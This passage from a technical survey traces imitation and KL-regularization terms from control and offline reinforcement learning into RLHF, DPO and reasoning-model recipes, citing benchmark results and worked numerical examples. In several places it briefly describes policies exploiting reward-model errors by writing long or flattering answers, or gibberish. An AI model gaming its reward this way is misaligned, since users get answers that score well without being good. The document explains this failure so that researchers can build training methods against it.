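The parallels between InstructGPT and earlier work in control are useful but inexact. AlphaStar, like InstructGPT, kept its policy close to a frozen clone in situations the policy itself had reached, but it probably used forward KL, and its reward was the actual result of each game. DQfD, like InstructGPT, added a supervised loss on stored data to reinforcement learning. However, its data showed people playing the game the agent had to learn, whereas most pretraining text does not show anyone following instructions. The pretraining loss is closer in purpose to VPT's penalty, which kept the Minecraft agent from forgetting skills that had not yet earned reward.

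### Documented influence and parallels

The citations support only some of these connections. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Stiennon and colleagues cite DQfD or AlphaStar. The AlphaStar article came out shortly after Ziegler and colleagues' paper, and AlphaStar's developers traced their penalty to policy distillation. The two teams appear to have arrived at similar penalties independently. Ouyang and colleagues say they followed both earlier OpenAI papers, and they present the pretraining loss as a fix for lost skills, without tracing it to DQfD.

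DQfD is indirectly connected to RLHF through an Atari paper by Ibarz and colleagues, who ran DQfD on a reward model trained from human preferences. All three OpenAI papers cite it as earlier work on learning rewards from people, and each shares at least one author with it. The OpenAI researchers therefore knew of a system that combined a learned reward with demonstrations, but they took their imitation term from KL control.

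### What changed between control and text

In offline reinforcement learning, the anchor's probabilities are usually unknown, so BEAR needed a behavior model. In RLHF, the anchor is a language model that gives the exact probability of any answer, including answers no person has written, so the program can compute the log-ratio for each answer.

The average over all possible answers still has to be estimated. The usual estimate uses the log-ratio of the policy's and anchor's probabilities for the sampled tokens, and it can be very noisy. Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the anchor gives them 0.8 and 0.2. A single sample yields either −0.47 or 0.92, although the true KL is 0.22 and can never be negative. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) instead sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, which would give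 0.22 every time in this example. The models compute all of these probabilities anyway, so the sum adds negligible computation.

RLHF also trains on fresh samples. The 2019 chatbots learned from a fixed log, which contained no human reactions to the new sentences they might produce. InstructGPT's policy could write any answer and get a score for it immediately. If its value function overestimated some kind of answer, further samples could correct the estimate, as they do for a robot that keeps collecting data while it trains.

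But the fresh samples correct only the estimate of the reward model's score. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers, it will overrate the new samples too. In RLHF, the KL penalty therefore mainly keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, whereas in offline dialogue it mostly limited extrapolation error. The change was gradual, since Jaques and colleagues had already warned that nobody knows the true reward for a good conversation and that a bot can exploit a simple substitute. The evidence from control that is most relevant to language models comes from systems with learned rewards, such as Ibarz and colleagues' agents.

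### A likelihood term for preference optimization

In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of compared answers, so it loses the advantage of fresh samples. It also constrains only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose one update lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12, while another raises the preferred answer's by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 9. Both updates open a gap of 10, so at β = 0.1 the recorded choice has a predicted probability of 73% in either case, and the DPO loss is the same. But the first update makes both answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to answers that nobody compared.

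A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer y⁺:

DPO loss − w · log π(y⁺|x)

At w = 0.1, the loss is 0.3 lower for the second update than for the first, so training now favors the second. The imitation term is plain behavior cloning on stored answers and, like DQfD's margin loss, is used alongside an objective that compares alternatives.

Zhihan Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that this term also follows from caution about the reward. In their paper's title, they call the SFT loss "implicitly an adversarial regularizer". They choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic reward function that still fits the human comparisons, measuring success relative to the preferred answers in the dataset.

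The derivation starts from DPO's formula for the reward, β · log [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x), where π is the best policy for that reward. The highest value that any policy can reach, after paying the KL penalty, is β · log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of the preferred answer leaves

−β · log [ π(y⁺|x) / μ(y⁺|x) ]

The pessimistic reward function makes this advantage over the preferred answer as small as possible while still predicting the recorded choices. Because μ does not change during training, the result is the DPO loss plus η · β · [−log π(y⁺|x)], where η sets the strength of the pessimism. This added SFT loss discourages the policy from favoring untested answers as if they were much better than those people liked. The derivation requires that the policy and the pessimistic reward can be optimized in either order, and the guarantee also depends on how well the comparisons cover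 good answers.

Meta trained its open model Llama 3 (2024) using DPO with β = 0.1 and an imitation term, an SFT loss on the preferred answers with a weight of 0.2. Meta reported that this term preserved the format of answers and stopped the preferred ones from becoming less likely. Nvidia added a similar loss for its open model Nemotron-4 340B (2024), partly because other models had written many of the answers being compared.

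The SFT loss can do harm when the stored answers are poor. Samuel and colleagues wanted a fluent Norwegian assistant but had no good collection of human-written answers in the language. They compared fine-tuning on machine-translated answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Native speakers found the model trained with reinforcement learning more fluent in 67.5% of comparisons. Even small amounts of translated text in training reduced fluency. Adding an SFT loss to DPO would also raise the probability of unnatural answers if they appeared in the data as preferred, though the study did not test this combination.

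### What recent methods keep

Samuel and colleagues kept the KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the language model that scored its answers. Their version covers the full vocabulary, so they found no need for a separate entropy bonus. They cite the 2019 dialogue paper for the penalty, so current work can still be traced back to KL control.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also kept the KL term but did not rely on it for safety. They trained a separate model to recognize harmful answers and subtracted a penalty whenever the average harm score exceeded a threshold. A separate penalty makes sense because the KL term does little to discourage a harmful answer that the SFT model already gives fairly often.

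Brown and colleagues kept the objective and changed the algorithm. They argue that PPO, the usual choice for RLHF, handles the KL penalty in an ad hoc way. Their method, KLQ, returns to Q-learning, which Sequence Tutor had used, and defines the critic through the policy:

Q(s, a) = τ · log [ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] + V(s)

τ is the imitation weight and V(s) is a learned value for the text so far. Any change to the Q-function therefore changes the policy. With a one-billion-parameter model, KLQ matched PPO on the training objective, and a language model judge chose KLQ's answers more often than PPO's.

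How much imitation these methods need still depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), reducing β caused a sharp drop in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance was better at smaller values of β.

Later work has kept InstructGPT's pretraining loss less often than its KL penalty. The pretraining loss does not appear in the training objectives of Samuel and colleagues or of Brown and colleagues, and DAR's two-anchor objective from 2026 also relies on KL penalties alone. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty too, because a program can check a mathematical answer and there may be no reward model to exploit.

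## Reasoning models: dropping the KL penalty and mixing demonstrations back in

A *reasoning model* is a language model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. Developers usually train it with rewards for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. Since 2025, many developers have dropped the KL penalty that InstructGPT used, and some have added demonstrations to the reinforcement learning loss instead.

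### Recipes without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't. To make the matching reliable, it uses problems that a language model has rewritten so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asks for a + b + c. The checker rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, but a policy can't raise its score from the checker through flattery or length. RLHF uses the KL penalty mainly to limit that kind of exploitation, so the main reason for the penalty doesn't apply here.

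The penalty also grows with the length of the answer. Suppose training makes every token of an answer 5% more likely than under the anchor. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is about 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens but 4.9 for one of 5,000 tokens, which is more than the 2-point difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. This shows that the penalty would get in the way, but not whether the drift does any harm.

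DAPO builds on GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and computes each answer's advantage relative to the group's average reward. It still limits individual updates by *clipping*. Raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its value when the policy wrote the answer, or lowering it below 0.8 times that value, brings no further gain in the training objective. Clipping slows the policy's drift from its starting point but does not limit the total distance. If a token's probability started at 1% and rose by a factor of 1.28 in each round, it would reach nearly 12% after ten rounds.

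Starting from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The ablation adds five changes one at a time, and the largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping problems that the model always or never solves. Removing the KL term is not one of the five, so the ablation doesn't show whether the removal helped.

Later recipes dropped the KL penalty anyway. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in dropping it for very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used DAPO's objective as its default. The evidence for dropping it is mostly that models trained this way do well, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of runs with and without the penalty.

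Other researchers have kept a KL term, sometimes for a new purpose. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, designed a method, KLPO, for agents that use tools. An episode can last minutes, so the machines that collect data often run an older copy of the policy than the one in training. Even with identical parameters, differences in software can give the two copies slightly different probabilities. KLPO penalizes reverse KL toward μ, the copy that collected the data. The best policy π\* has the same closed form as in AWAC, and taking its logarithm gives

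β · log [ π\*(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] = A(s, a) − constant

AWAC fits this policy by weighted cloning, whereas KLPO fits the equation by least squares. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, the target probability for the better token at β = 0.1 is 0.88. KLPO needs only one answer per prompt and no separate reference model. But its anchor changes whenever the data-collecting machines receive a new copy of the model, so the penalty keeps updates stable without preserving the original model's behavior.

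### LUFFY: one demonstration in every group

Dropping the penalty does not help exploration. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, proved a worst-case lower bound on the exploration needed. If a solution takes H steps with B options at each, a learner without demonstrations may have to try at least Bᴴ/4 complete answers to reach a 50% success rate. With four options and 20 steps, that is about 275 billion answers. The proof places the solution at random among all possible answers, though, and a pretrained model starts with much better guesses.

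*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called LUFFY. For each question, the model writes seven answers, and the eighth is a correct demonstration from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average over all eight.

This sets the imitation weight automatically. The demonstration's advantage equals the number of wrong answers divided by eight, so it is 0.875 if the model fails all seven attempts and 0.125 if it fails one. If the model never fails, the advantage is zero and imitation stops for that problem. DQfD's margin loss, by contrast, applies in full however well the agent plays. DAPG's weight fades, but on a fixed schedule and equally for good and bad demonstrations. LUFFY is closer to the Q-filter, but uses checked answers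 instead of a critic's estimates.

The loss also treats some demonstrated tokens as more important than others. Yan and colleagues first multiplied each token's contribution by its current probability p, a standard correction for data from another policy. The model then reinforced tokens it already favored and ignored unfamiliar ones, and its early lead over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. They therefore replaced p in the objective with

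f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

The gradient of f is the gradient of the token's log-probability, which behavior cloning follows, multiplied by a weight of 0.1p/(p + 0.1)². A token with a probability of 1% now gets a weight of 0.083 instead of 0.01, while one with a probability of 90% gets 0.09 instead of 0.9.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, and averaged its scores over six mathematics tests. The average was 50.1 with LUFFY, 48.2 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning, and 45.5 with reinforcement learning alone. Adding an SFT loss to reinforcement learning, the option closest to DQfD, gave 40.1, worse than using no demonstrations. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B learned nothing from reinforcement learning alone but improved steadily with LUFFY.

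### CHORD: a weight that fades from 0.9 to 0.05

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, used an explicit imitation weight. Their method, CHORD, minimizes

(1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · SFT loss

where μ is now a number between 0 and 1. They left the KL term out of the GRPO loss to avoid restricting performance. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ starts at 1 and then switches to 0. In the version called CHORD-μ, the weight instead falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and stays there. The ratio of imitation to reward thus drops from 9 to about 0.05, a 171-fold decrease. DAPG's weight also decays, but it keeps shrinking toward zero.

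The CHORD experiments compared fading and constant weights, which the DAPG experiments did not. Every constant μ gave lower rewards than the fading one. A μ of 0.02 brought no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone, and 0.1 and 0.5 did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a constant weight continually pulling the model between two styles of reasoning. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 659 tokens per mathematics answer before training, while the demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,132. They also tried a weight that shrank as the average reward rose, which could work but needed heavy tuning.

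The demonstrator's influence remained after fading. CHORD-μ's final answers averaged 6,081 tokens, almost as long as the demonstrations. A second version, CHORD-φ, therefore keeps μ at 0.1 and weights each demonstrated token by p(1 − p). Its answers averaged 2,444 tokens.

LUFFY and CHORD weight unfamiliar tokens in opposite ways. The table shows how much each method scales the cloning gradient, before LUFFY multiplies it by the advantage and CHORD by μ.

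| Model's probability for the demonstrated token | Plain cloning | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Yan and colleagues see unlikely tokens as possible signs of skills the model lacks, while Zhang and colleagues see the least likely ones as a threat to skills it already has. The difference may come from their starting models. LUFFY's main experiments used a base model, but CHORD began with one that already had an established way of answering.

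On most tests, CHORD scored modestly higher than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. AMC is another mathematics contest, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
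| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

CHORD-μ lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro relative to the two-stage method, so its gains in mathematics came with weaker general performance.

### UFT: hints that shrink to nothing

UFT gives the model the beginning of a solution and asks it to finish. Nair and colleagues did something similar when they started some block-stacking episodes from the middle of a demonstration. The expected share of the solution that the model sees falls smoothly from 95% to 5% over 300 steps, and the last 200 steps use no hints. The objective is

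reward − β · KL(π ‖ μ) + β · log-probability of the hint

Here μ is again the anchor policy. UFT therefore keeps RLHF's reverse KL penalty and adds behavior cloning, both with β = 0.001. This is a twentieth of InstructGPT's β, so the penalty would take only 0.24 points from the 5,000-token answer described earlier. The cloning weight stays constant, but imitation fades because the text it covers gets shorter. As in DAPG, the schedule does not depend on the learner's progress.

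The benefit depended on the model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 9.5 over nine tests with UFT, 7.3 with fine-tuning then reinforcement learning, and 3.3 with reinforcement learning alone. With 3 billion parameters, the averages were 30.9, 17.3 and 32.2, respectively. The larger model could already find correct answers, so it gained nothing on average from demonstrations, just as DQfD gained little in Atari games where random play finds rewards. On Llama-3.2-3B, UFT scored lower than fine-tuning then reinforcement learning, at 3.7 versus 4.8.

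The 17.3 baseline looks weak because fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions had lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 17.1 to 15.3 before reinforcement learning began. A two-stage pipeline with better demonstrations might have done much better.

### The baselines had bugs

In April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues reported in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that errors in widely used training software had weakened the baselines in many of these comparisons. To save memory, the software splits each batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, sent only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer.

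Another bug caused several fine-tuning programs to average the loss within each piece and then average the results. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter piece counts nine times as much as one in the longer piece, although all tokens should count equally. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of fine-tuning alone from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests. LUFFY and similar methods were trained with different software, so the DeepSpeed bug hurt only the baselines.

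Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected pipeline with LUFFY and four later methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same training problems and demonstrations. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Method | How demonstrations enter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Before reinforcement learning | 57.0 |
| SRFT | Both losses in every batch, with a weight based on the policy's randomness | 53.2 |
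| HPT | Imitation when all of the model's attempts fail, reinforcement learning otherwise | 52.7 |
| Corrected fine-tuning alone | No reinforcement learning | 52.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | The model completes the beginning of a demonstration | 51.8 |
| LUFFY | One demonstration in each group | 50.1 |
| ReLIFT | Periodic fine-tuning on problems the model can't solve | 48.8 |

Limozin and colleagues ran ReLIFT themselves and took the other mixed methods' scores from the original papers. When they re-ran LUFFY, it scored only 46.3. On Llama-3.1-8B, over five mathematics tests, the corrected pipeline scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. SRFT did better than the corrected pipeline on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the corrected pipeline still scored 55.6 in mathematics and used little more than half as much computation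 as LUFFY.

The result seems to contradict the robot experiments, in which a good starting policy was not enough, but those experiments differed in two ways. In block stacking, an untrained critic destroyed the clone within one epoch, but GRPO has no critic. DAPG's clones usually failed at their tasks, so reinforcement learning had little success to build on. The fine-tuned Qwen model began reinforcement learning with more than 80% of the maximum training reward, and the Llama model with about 60%. A separate imitation term adds less when the clone already succeeds so often.

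No mixed method in the comparison started from a correctly fine-tuned model, so adding demonstrations at that point might still help. Limozin and colleagues name CHORD and UFT as methods whose baselines may need checking, but did not re-run either. They studied only mathematics, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### RL's Razor: staying close without a penalty

Removing the KL penalty would be safer if reinforcement learning stayed near the original model without it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that it stays closer than supervised fine-tuning does. Among the policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own outputs tends to find one close to the original, whereas fine-tuning on other people's answers can end up far away.

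Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They then took versions that were equally good at the new task and compared them on unrelated older tasks. Reinforcement learning left the older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

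To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a problem small enough that they could train a network to convergence many times. They trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothes, then taught it to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so many different policies could score perfectly. The forward KL from the original policy, measured on the digit pictures, best predicted how much the network forgot about clothes. A quadratic function of this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%.

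The forward KL explained 71% in the language models. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure, which comes from the digit network.

Two further experiments tested whether forgetting depends on distance from the original model rather than on the training algorithm. Suppose the original network gives a picture of a 4 the label 4 with probability 50% and the label 6, which also counts as correct, with probability 10%. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the same proportions, at 83% and 17%. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen this way caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers. An offline method that used wrong answers still behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. The difference came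 from whether the model generated its own training data.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under simplifying assumptions about the set of possible policies, policy gradient training converges to the perfect policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. RLHF's closed-form solution approaches the same policy as β approaches zero. The factor exp(r/β) then gives correct answers overwhelmingly more weight than wrong ones, but it multiplies all correct answers by the same amount, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the anchor. In this idealized case, training with a very small KL penalty gives nearly the same policy as training with none.

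The argument does not extend to faulty reward models. A checker may accept thousands of answers, so a policy can earn full reward with answers the original policy was already likely to give. But a reward model gives almost every answer a different score, and the policy with the highest expected score always writes the top-scoring answer, however strange it is. Ziegler and colleagues' policy also trained on its own samples, and it produced gibberish without the KL penalty.

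Other evidence suggests that distance predicts forgetting less reliably than the digit experiment implies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved less and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, forward KL accounted for only 27% of the variation in forgetting (a correlation of 0.52), and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. The study estimated each KL from 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

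VPT is harder to explain with this theory. Its Minecraft agent learned from its own play, yet it stalled without a KL penalty, apparently because it had lost skills that had not yet earned reward. The theorem describes the policy that training eventually converges to, and this agent stalled long before it could make a diamond pickaxe. Shenfeld and colleagues tested for forgetting on tasks their models no longer needed, whereas VPT's agent still needed the skills it lost, so forgetting them also kept it from finding more reward.

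## Matching the data's frequencies or only staying within its range

Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL to predict forgetting, but RLHF penalizes reverse KL, TD3+BC penalizes squared distance between actions, and DQfD compares action values. These measures can give different answers about which of two policies is closer to the same data. Two ideas of closeness underlie them. A *density constraint* requires the policy to take each action about as often as the data does. A *support constraint* only forbids actions that the data hardly contains and lets the policy choose freely among the rest.

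### One anchor under five measures

Suppose an anchor policy chooses among three motor commands in some state. It picks command A (value 0) with probability 0.90, B (value 0.8) with probability 0.099 and C (value 0.1) with probability 0.001. For each command, the table gives the penalty for a policy that always picks it.

| Measure | Example | Always A | Always B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
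| Squared distance | TD3+BC | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Margin loss | DQfD | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| Forward KL | VPT | 0.15 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Reverse KL | RLHF | 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Support constraint, threshold 0.01 | – | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Forward KL is infinite for a policy that never picks A, so the forward KL row uses a policy that still gives each of the other commands a probability of 1%. The margin row uses assumed critic values of 1 for the chosen command and 0 for the others.

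C is 900 times rarer than A, but squared distance penalizes it no more than A because the two commands are close together. This makes sense for motor forces, where a small change in the command usually has a small effect. The margin loss and forward KL mostly penalize the policy for not choosing A, so they hardly distinguish B from C. Reverse KL does distinguish them, but it also penalizes B heavily.

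The difference matters when the critic is wrong about the rare command. Suppose the critic values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3, but C is really worth −5. Under the reverse KL penalty, a policy that always takes one command picks B only if the imitation weight is between about 0.44 and 0.45. It picks A if the weight is higher and C if it is lower. If the policy can randomize, a weight of 0.44 gives each command a probability of about one third. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.01 picks B without such tuning. The constraint would be the worse choice if C really were worth 3, because it would exclude C however accurate the critic was.

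### Two peaks in the anchor, one in the policy

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the policy can't reproduce the anchor's shape. Half of the drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −0.8 and half by steering to +0.8. Suppose each group varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy is a single bell curve.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
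| Narrow curve around +0.8 | 63 | 0.69 |
| Wide curve around 0 | 1.4 | about 11 |

Forward KL favors the wide curve, which covers both groups of drivers but puts almost half of its probability between −0.5 and +0.5, where the drivers almost never steered. Reverse KL favors the narrow curve, which matches one group and leaves out the other. Leaving out half of the anchor's behavior adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the reverse KL.

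RLHF makes a language model's answers less varied because small differences in reward are combined with a low imitation weight, β. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one 0.1 higher. The best policy picks the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and 73% of the time at β = 0.1. Reverse KL's tendency to settle on one peak is sometimes given as the reason for the lost variety, but this explanation is incomplete. A language model assigns a separate probability to every possible next token, so it can represent many peaks, and reverse KL preserves their proportions when the rewards are equal.

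### BCQ and BEAR

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced BCQ, an early offline method that restricts the available actions instead of adding a penalty. A generative model trained on the logged data proposes n actions, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and BCQ takes the action with the highest critic value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is behavior cloning, and as both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

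The number of proposals acts as a soft threshold on how rare a command can be and still be proposed. In the three-command example, ten proposals include B 65% of the time and C only 1%, but a thousand proposals include C 63% of the time.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simplified version of BCQ, with a table of values instead of neural networks, finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behavior that produced the log. The proof assumes that each action always has the same result in a given state and that the log contains the states its actions lead to, as a log of whole episodes does.

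Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued that BCQ stays too close to the data's frequencies. If the data comes from a nearly random policy, a density constraint makes the learner act randomly too, even though the data covers every action well. With ten equally common actions, for example, a policy that always takes the best one has a reverse KL of 2.3 nats from the behavior policy. They therefore proposed a support constraint, which sets π(a|s) to zero wherever the behavior policy's probability is below a threshold ε and leaves all other probabilities free.

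Their analysis bounds how far the learned values end up from the best possible ones:

γ/(1 − γ)² · [ C · δ + α · (1 − γ)/γ ]

Here δ is the critic's error on the actions that the constraint allows, averaged over the data. C measures how much more often the allowed policies could visit some states than those states appear in the data, and α is the value lost because the constraint may rule out the best policy. Loosening the constraint lowers α and raises C. The theorem assumes that C is finite and that δ bounds the critic's error at every step of training.

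A second theorem shows that C stays finite under a support constraint if a single behavior policy produced the data, but the bound is loose. If the rarest state that the allowed policies can reach makes up a thousandth of the data, then at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the bound allows C to grow by a factor of about 98,000. The theorems explain the trade-off, but they don't show that a support constraint will work well in a particular task.

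BEAR, the practical algorithm, limits the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) instead of applying the threshold. MMD is estimated by sampling a few actions from the policy and a few from the data, then comparing the similarity of actions within each group to their similarity across groups. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, MMD computed from a small number of samples depended mainly on the range of the data and little on its frequencies. BEAR worked best with about four or five samples.

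BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ and TD3 on data from partly trained policies. Replacing MMD with a KL penalty lowered scores on this data, even after manual tuning, although KL did well on data from an optimal policy. This fits the argument for support constraints, since a learner has more reason to depart from the data's frequencies when the data is mediocre.

### The evidence after BEAR

Wu, Tucker and Nachum tested this argument in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a common framework called BRAC. They compared MMD, two ways of computing KL, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For each measure and each of four simulated robots, they searched six learning rates and five imitation weights and kept the combination with the best average over five datasets. No measure was consistently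 better or worse than the others. They also briefly tried two measures designed for support constraints and saw no clear benefit.

Two of their observations weaken BEAR's evidence. The policy almost never satisfied BEAR's recommended limit on MMD, so the automatically adjusted imitation weight kept rising during training, and BEAR was in effect using a large penalty instead of a constraint. KL also looked worse than MMD when they reused MMD's best settings for it, but the difference disappeared once they tuned KL separately.

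Wu, Tucker and Nachum suspected the distinction mattered little because their robots' data varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state. If almost every state has one recorded action, matching frequencies and staying in range are nearly the same. They expected a larger difference in *contextual bandits*, where the learner makes one decision per situation. Theorists often model RLHF as a contextual bandit.

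*BRAC+* (2021) found the opposite of BEAR's result. On two datasets that mixed medium and expert behavior, KL worked much better than MMD, which did no better than cloning. The data had several peaks, and MMD gave low penalties to actions outside all of them. MMD therefore seems to be a poor support constraint when support and density differ most. This is stronger evidence against MMD than against support constraints in general.

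SPOT estimates the data's density directly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generative model of the logged actions and used it to add a penalty to TD3's objective:

Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log μ(π(s)|s)

SPOT's derivation starts from a hard threshold on the density of the policy's actions under the data in every state. Since this is impractical to enforce, SPOT requires only that the average log-density be high enough, and turns that requirement into a penalty with weight λ. It did at least as well as five other methods at every level of strictness, measured by how unlikely the least likely 5% of the policy's actions were under the data. On nine walking-robot datasets, SPOT totaled 773.0 and IQL 692.4, but in six mazes IQL was ahead, by 392.4 to 359.6. λ was chosen by testing policies in the simulator, as many offline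 researchers do.

SPOT's penalty is reverse KL without the entropy part, so for a policy that always takes the same action, it equals the reverse KL row of the table above. The penalty is 22 times as large for B as for A, although both are well within the data, so it is not a pure support constraint.

In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed how matching the data's frequencies can go wrong in a small grid world. The correct move became rarer in the data as the agent got closer to the goal, and BRAC's policy chose it less often too. SPOT's policy chose the correct move while it was fairly common, then switched to the wrong one, which was more common.

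The OSC method gives the same credit λ to every action whose density exceeds the threshold and none to the rest. It totaled 818.2 on the nine walking-robot datasets. In the mazes it totaled 374.3, compared with SPOT's previous 359.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. OSC also used a more accurate density model than SPOT. When SPOT's penalty used that model too, OSC still did better in every environment compared, so the flat credit itself seems to help. With SPOT's original density model, however, OSC did poorly in many environments. A small density error near the threshold can switch the whole credit on or off, but it changes SPOT's penalty only slightly.

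When Fujimoto and Gu introduced TD3+BC, they argued that no fundamental principle favors one divergence or distance over another, and they chose squared distance for its simplicity. The BRAC comparison supports this as a general rule for ordinary robot data. But the choice can matter when good actions are rare in the data, as in the grid world, or when several distinct actions are common, as in the datasets with several peaks.

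In language models, a support constraint avoids OSC's problem of estimating the density, because the SFT model gives exact probabilities. But a threshold on the probability of a whole answer is impractical, because even an ordinary long answer is extremely unlikely. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the answer's probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A threshold on each token would be easier to set, but many slightly unusual tokens can still add up to a very strange answer.

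### Replacing KL in preference optimization

DPO's derivation also works with other measures of distance. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function f of the ratio π/μ over the anchor's answers. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) start from a 2023 result by Wang and others, which gives the reward for which a policy π\* is optimal under such a penalty:

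r(x, y) = β · f′( π\*(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt

The result requires f to be differentiable and its derivative f′ to be undefined at zero, which guarantees that the best policy gives every answer some probability. Choosing f(z) = z log z gives reverse KL and ordinary DPO, while f(z) = −log z gives forward KL. In the example of two equally likely answers with scores 0.1 apart, at β = 0.02, the lower-scoring answer keeps a probability of 9% under forward KL and 0.7% under reverse KL. The choice of divergence can therefore preserve variety without a larger β, although the same β doesn't make different divergences equally strong penalties.

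Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak a guard against exploiting the reward. Their alternative is the *chi-squared divergence*. Apart from constants, it is the average of π/μ over the trained policy's answers, whereas reverse KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. In the three-command example, the average ratio is 1.1 for always choosing A, 10.1 for B and 1,000 for C. The chi-squared penalty for C is therefore about 100 times the penalty for B, while under KL it is only three times as large.

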